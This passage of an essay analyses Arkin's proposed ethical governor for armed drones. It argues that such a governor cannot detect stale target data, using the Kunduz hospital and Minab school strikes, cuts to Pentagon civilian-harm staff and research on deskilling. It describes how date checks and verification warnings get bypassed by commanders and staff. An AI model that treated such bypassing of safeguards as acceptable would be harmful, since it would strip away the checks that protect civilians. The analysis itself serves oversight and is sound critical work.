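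Headquarters revises the rules of engagement to ban 500-pound bombs within 1,000 feet of any home, but a drone that took off that morning with the old rules has lost contact.

| What changed | What the governor still has | What it does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital moved | The old address | Permits a bomb that damages the new hospital | Use a smaller weapon or hold fire |
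| Fighters use taxis | Convoys are made of trucks | Finds no obligation and holds fire | Treat the taxis as a possible target |
| Headquarters banned large bombs near homes | Yesterday's rules | Permits the bomb | Use a missile or hold fire |

Nothing in the governor registers a fault in any of these cases. The hospital log reads exactly as it did in the original test, down to the note that the bomb spared the hospital. The reason is simple. The governor's output is a function f of the data d that it receives, and if the world changes while the data stay the same, then

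f(d) = f(d)

before and after. Better reasoning inside f can't help, because there is nothing new to reason about. The evidence of a fault has to come from somewhere else.

One component of Arkin's design, the ethical adaptor, might respond. If troops reported dead patients, its "guilt" variable would rise and disable the bombs. But this would happen only after the first hospital had been hit, and only if somebody on the ground counted the dead. The adaptor wouldn't respond to the taxis the drone ignored, or to a breach of the new rules that hurt no one.

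An engineer could do better by dating every entry and having the governor hold fire when nobody has confirmed an entry recently enough. The governor could then detect that its map was old, though not that the hospital had moved. Staff under pressure could defeat this safeguard by renewing the date without looking at the building.

### The hospital at Kunduz

Two American strikes show how protected-site data fail in practice. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship supporting Afghan troops fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz run by Doctors Without Borders, which counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports from the official investigation that the military's no-strike list correctly included the hospital, and that the aircraft was supposed to attack a different building, which the Taliban had occupied. But the mission was urgent,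 so the crew took off 69 minutes early without adequate preparation. On the way, a communications system failed, and they could no longer receive updates from headquarters.

That November, General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that the crew had left without the no-strike list. He said a headquarters that had the list received the target's coordinates just before the attack, but nobody there noticed the match. Investigators blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures", according to Texas Public Radio (2016). They concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, but Doctors Without Borders disputes that conclusion.

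Kunduz is a good case for Arkin. Software compares coordinates more reliably than tired people do, and a governor with the no-strike list on board would have blocked the attack. But a robot that took off 69 minutes early with a broken radio might not have had the list either, and a governor that treats a missing statement as false would then have found no hospital and no prohibition. The simple remedy is to prevent the robot from arming until someone has loaded a current list, as long as no commander in a hurry can switch that check off.

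### The school at Minab

The record was wrong at Minab in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, and other counts are lower. By October the United States had not admitted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. The public has learned about the causes from satellite images and from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

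Those accounts agree that the military was using old information about the building, which had once been part of the base. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post show that workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed and flagged the changes. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry.

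The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains that database, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The agency's top priorities had been Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, rather than Iran's navy, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Low priority is an ordinary reason for a record to go stale. When the navy suddenly became a priority target, the military had to rely on entries that few people had been maintaining.

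The system also had something like the expiry dates suggested above. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that alerts in the target-development software prompted users to verify old intelligence again. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. A governor could have turned those warnings into a veto. But commanders willing to bypass a warning may also ask for the veto to be removed, or order someone to renew all the dates overnight.

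Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting software, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps officers identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. In March, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that by September, officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated imagery and staffing cuts. These accounts may be compatible, because software that proposes targets from an old database doesn't cause the errors in it but can leave people less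 time to notice them.

Arkin's governor would have allowed this strike. The database listed the site as a naval facility, so the governor would have received it as an identified military target, with no school on the map to trigger a prohibition. The Australian proposal MinAI, which checks for protected sites during the approach to the target, might have done better because it would have used a current view of the building in 2026, but only if its software could recognise a playground from the air.

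Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. If that is right, Article 57 requires an attacker to keep its data current, and an army can't plead that its software worked correctly.

The review after the strike also stalled. American damage assessment has three stages, and within a week the first two had indicated that the United States was responsible. The third is a full study of the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources say it would almost always follow a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that a separate independent investigation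 was meant to replace the third stage. That investigation's report reached Central Command in April, and lawmakers publicly demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

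An army that used governors would depend on this kind of review to find other wrong entries in the database. If one school stayed listed as a naval building for a decade, other entries are probably wrong too.

### American offices that did this work

Between 2022 and 2024, the Pentagon hired more than 160 people for roughly the tasks in the lower half of the inventory. Its plan for reducing civilian harm listed 133 actions. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, written by a member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, describes what the new teams did. Civilian environment teams mapped where people lived and which services they relied on. Red teams challenged the assumptions behind a proposed target. Assessment cells examined reports of harm and looked for patterns.

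Just Security puts the remaining staff at about 10% of the original number. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the commands, fell from nearly 40 people to 7. Central Command's team fell from about 10 to 1 during a campaign of thousands of strikes. The Pentagon has also fired the military's top lawyers, who advise its leaders on the laws of war, according to The Intercept (2026).

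The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024, that the Army had stopped funding both a shared database on civilian harm and the instructors who trained red teams, and that one regional or functional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. The Secretary had announced no decision on proposals to cut the programme, but officials stopped working on it because they expected it to be cut. The Inspector General concluded that the department may be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. The Under Secretary for Policy did not accept that he needed a plan to ensure compliance, and argued that the department was already meeting the law's requirements.

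The effect on review was visible within months. In May 2026 a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the leader of Central Command, whether his command had examined public allegations that almost 40 strikes had hit Iranian schools and hospitals. He said it had not. The Intercept (2026) reports that he also said the United States had no means to corroborate such reports. It notes that the database the Army had stopped funding could have helped. Five days later, according to Just Security, he testified that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only the Minab strike matched an American one. Even if he was right, a commander and his team can't review every doubtful strike this way.

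The cuts plausibly removed people who might have caught the mistake behind Minab, but they don't fully explain it. The building's entry was wrong years before 2025, and the earlier programme already had problems. The Inspector General found slow hiring and poor oversight, and the steering committee didn't settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

Keeping a governor's information current takes enough people to check it. If a command must recheck 5,000 protected sites and each takes an hour, ten people working 40 hours a week will finish in twelve and a half weeks. One person will need 125 weeks, or almost two and a half years, and the first entries will be out of date again long before then. The governor would run at the same speed in both cases, so nobody watching the robot would see the difference.

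### Whether judgment survives without firing decisions

Funding can replace lost staff faster than it can rebuild a lost skill. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that automation may cause soldiers to lose their moral skill. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom much as they learn a craft, through repeated experience of real situations, with feedback. If machines take over the situations in which soldiers practise, fewer soldiers will develop the skill, just as fewer machinists mastered their trade once automated tools did the cutting. Vallor doesn't think this is inevitable, and she allows that technology could also help people become more skilled.

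The argument predicts a delayed failure for the governor. The first officers to set its harm limits would have made firing decisions themselves. Suppose an army handed those decisions to robots in 2030, and officers need fifteen years to reach the rank that sets the limits. After about 2045, a growing share of the officers setting limits would know firing decisions only from reading a governor's logs, and the logs would not show that this had changed.

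Nobody has measured whether soldiers lose moral judgment this way. The nearest evidence comes from other trades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or recognising an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse.

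Doctors may lose some skill much sooner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to spot growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

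Both results suggest that people who rely on a machine get worse at noticing errors, which is the skill needed to keep a governor correct. The results support Vallor less well on proportionality. There is a right answer about a pilot's position or whether a colon has a growth, but experts disagree so widely about how much civilian harm is excessive that nobody could tell whether officers were getting worse at judging it.

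The obvious reply to Vallor is that most of the people in the inventory don't make firing decisions now. Military lawyers, imagery analysts and targeting staff learn their judgment from cases, colleagues and corrections. Armies at peace also keep up skills through exercises, sometimes for decades. Discussing film clips for an hour or so seems to have improved the conduct of the American brigade in Iraq that Warner and colleagues studied. According to The Intercept (2026), the Civilian Protection Center gave its basic course to 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies and other departments before the cuts.

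Judgment needs exercise, and the reply is right that this doesn't require live fire. But officers must do more than approve whatever appears on a screen, since the doctors in Poland were present at every examination and still seem to have lost some of their skill. Vallor's argument also reveals a weakness in exercises. The instructor who wrote the scenario provides the feedback, so officers may learn what he thinks and never discover that he has missed something.

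Reviewing real cases from the governor's log would partly fix this. Each week, officers could receive a sample of the shots it had allowed and blocked, with new imagery but without the governor's verdict, and decide each case before comparing answers. They would get practice on situations nobody had invented, and any disagreement with the governor would be a reason to check the map. But this only works if the imagery is new and someone has the authority to correct the database. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had the skill, but the correction had no effect.
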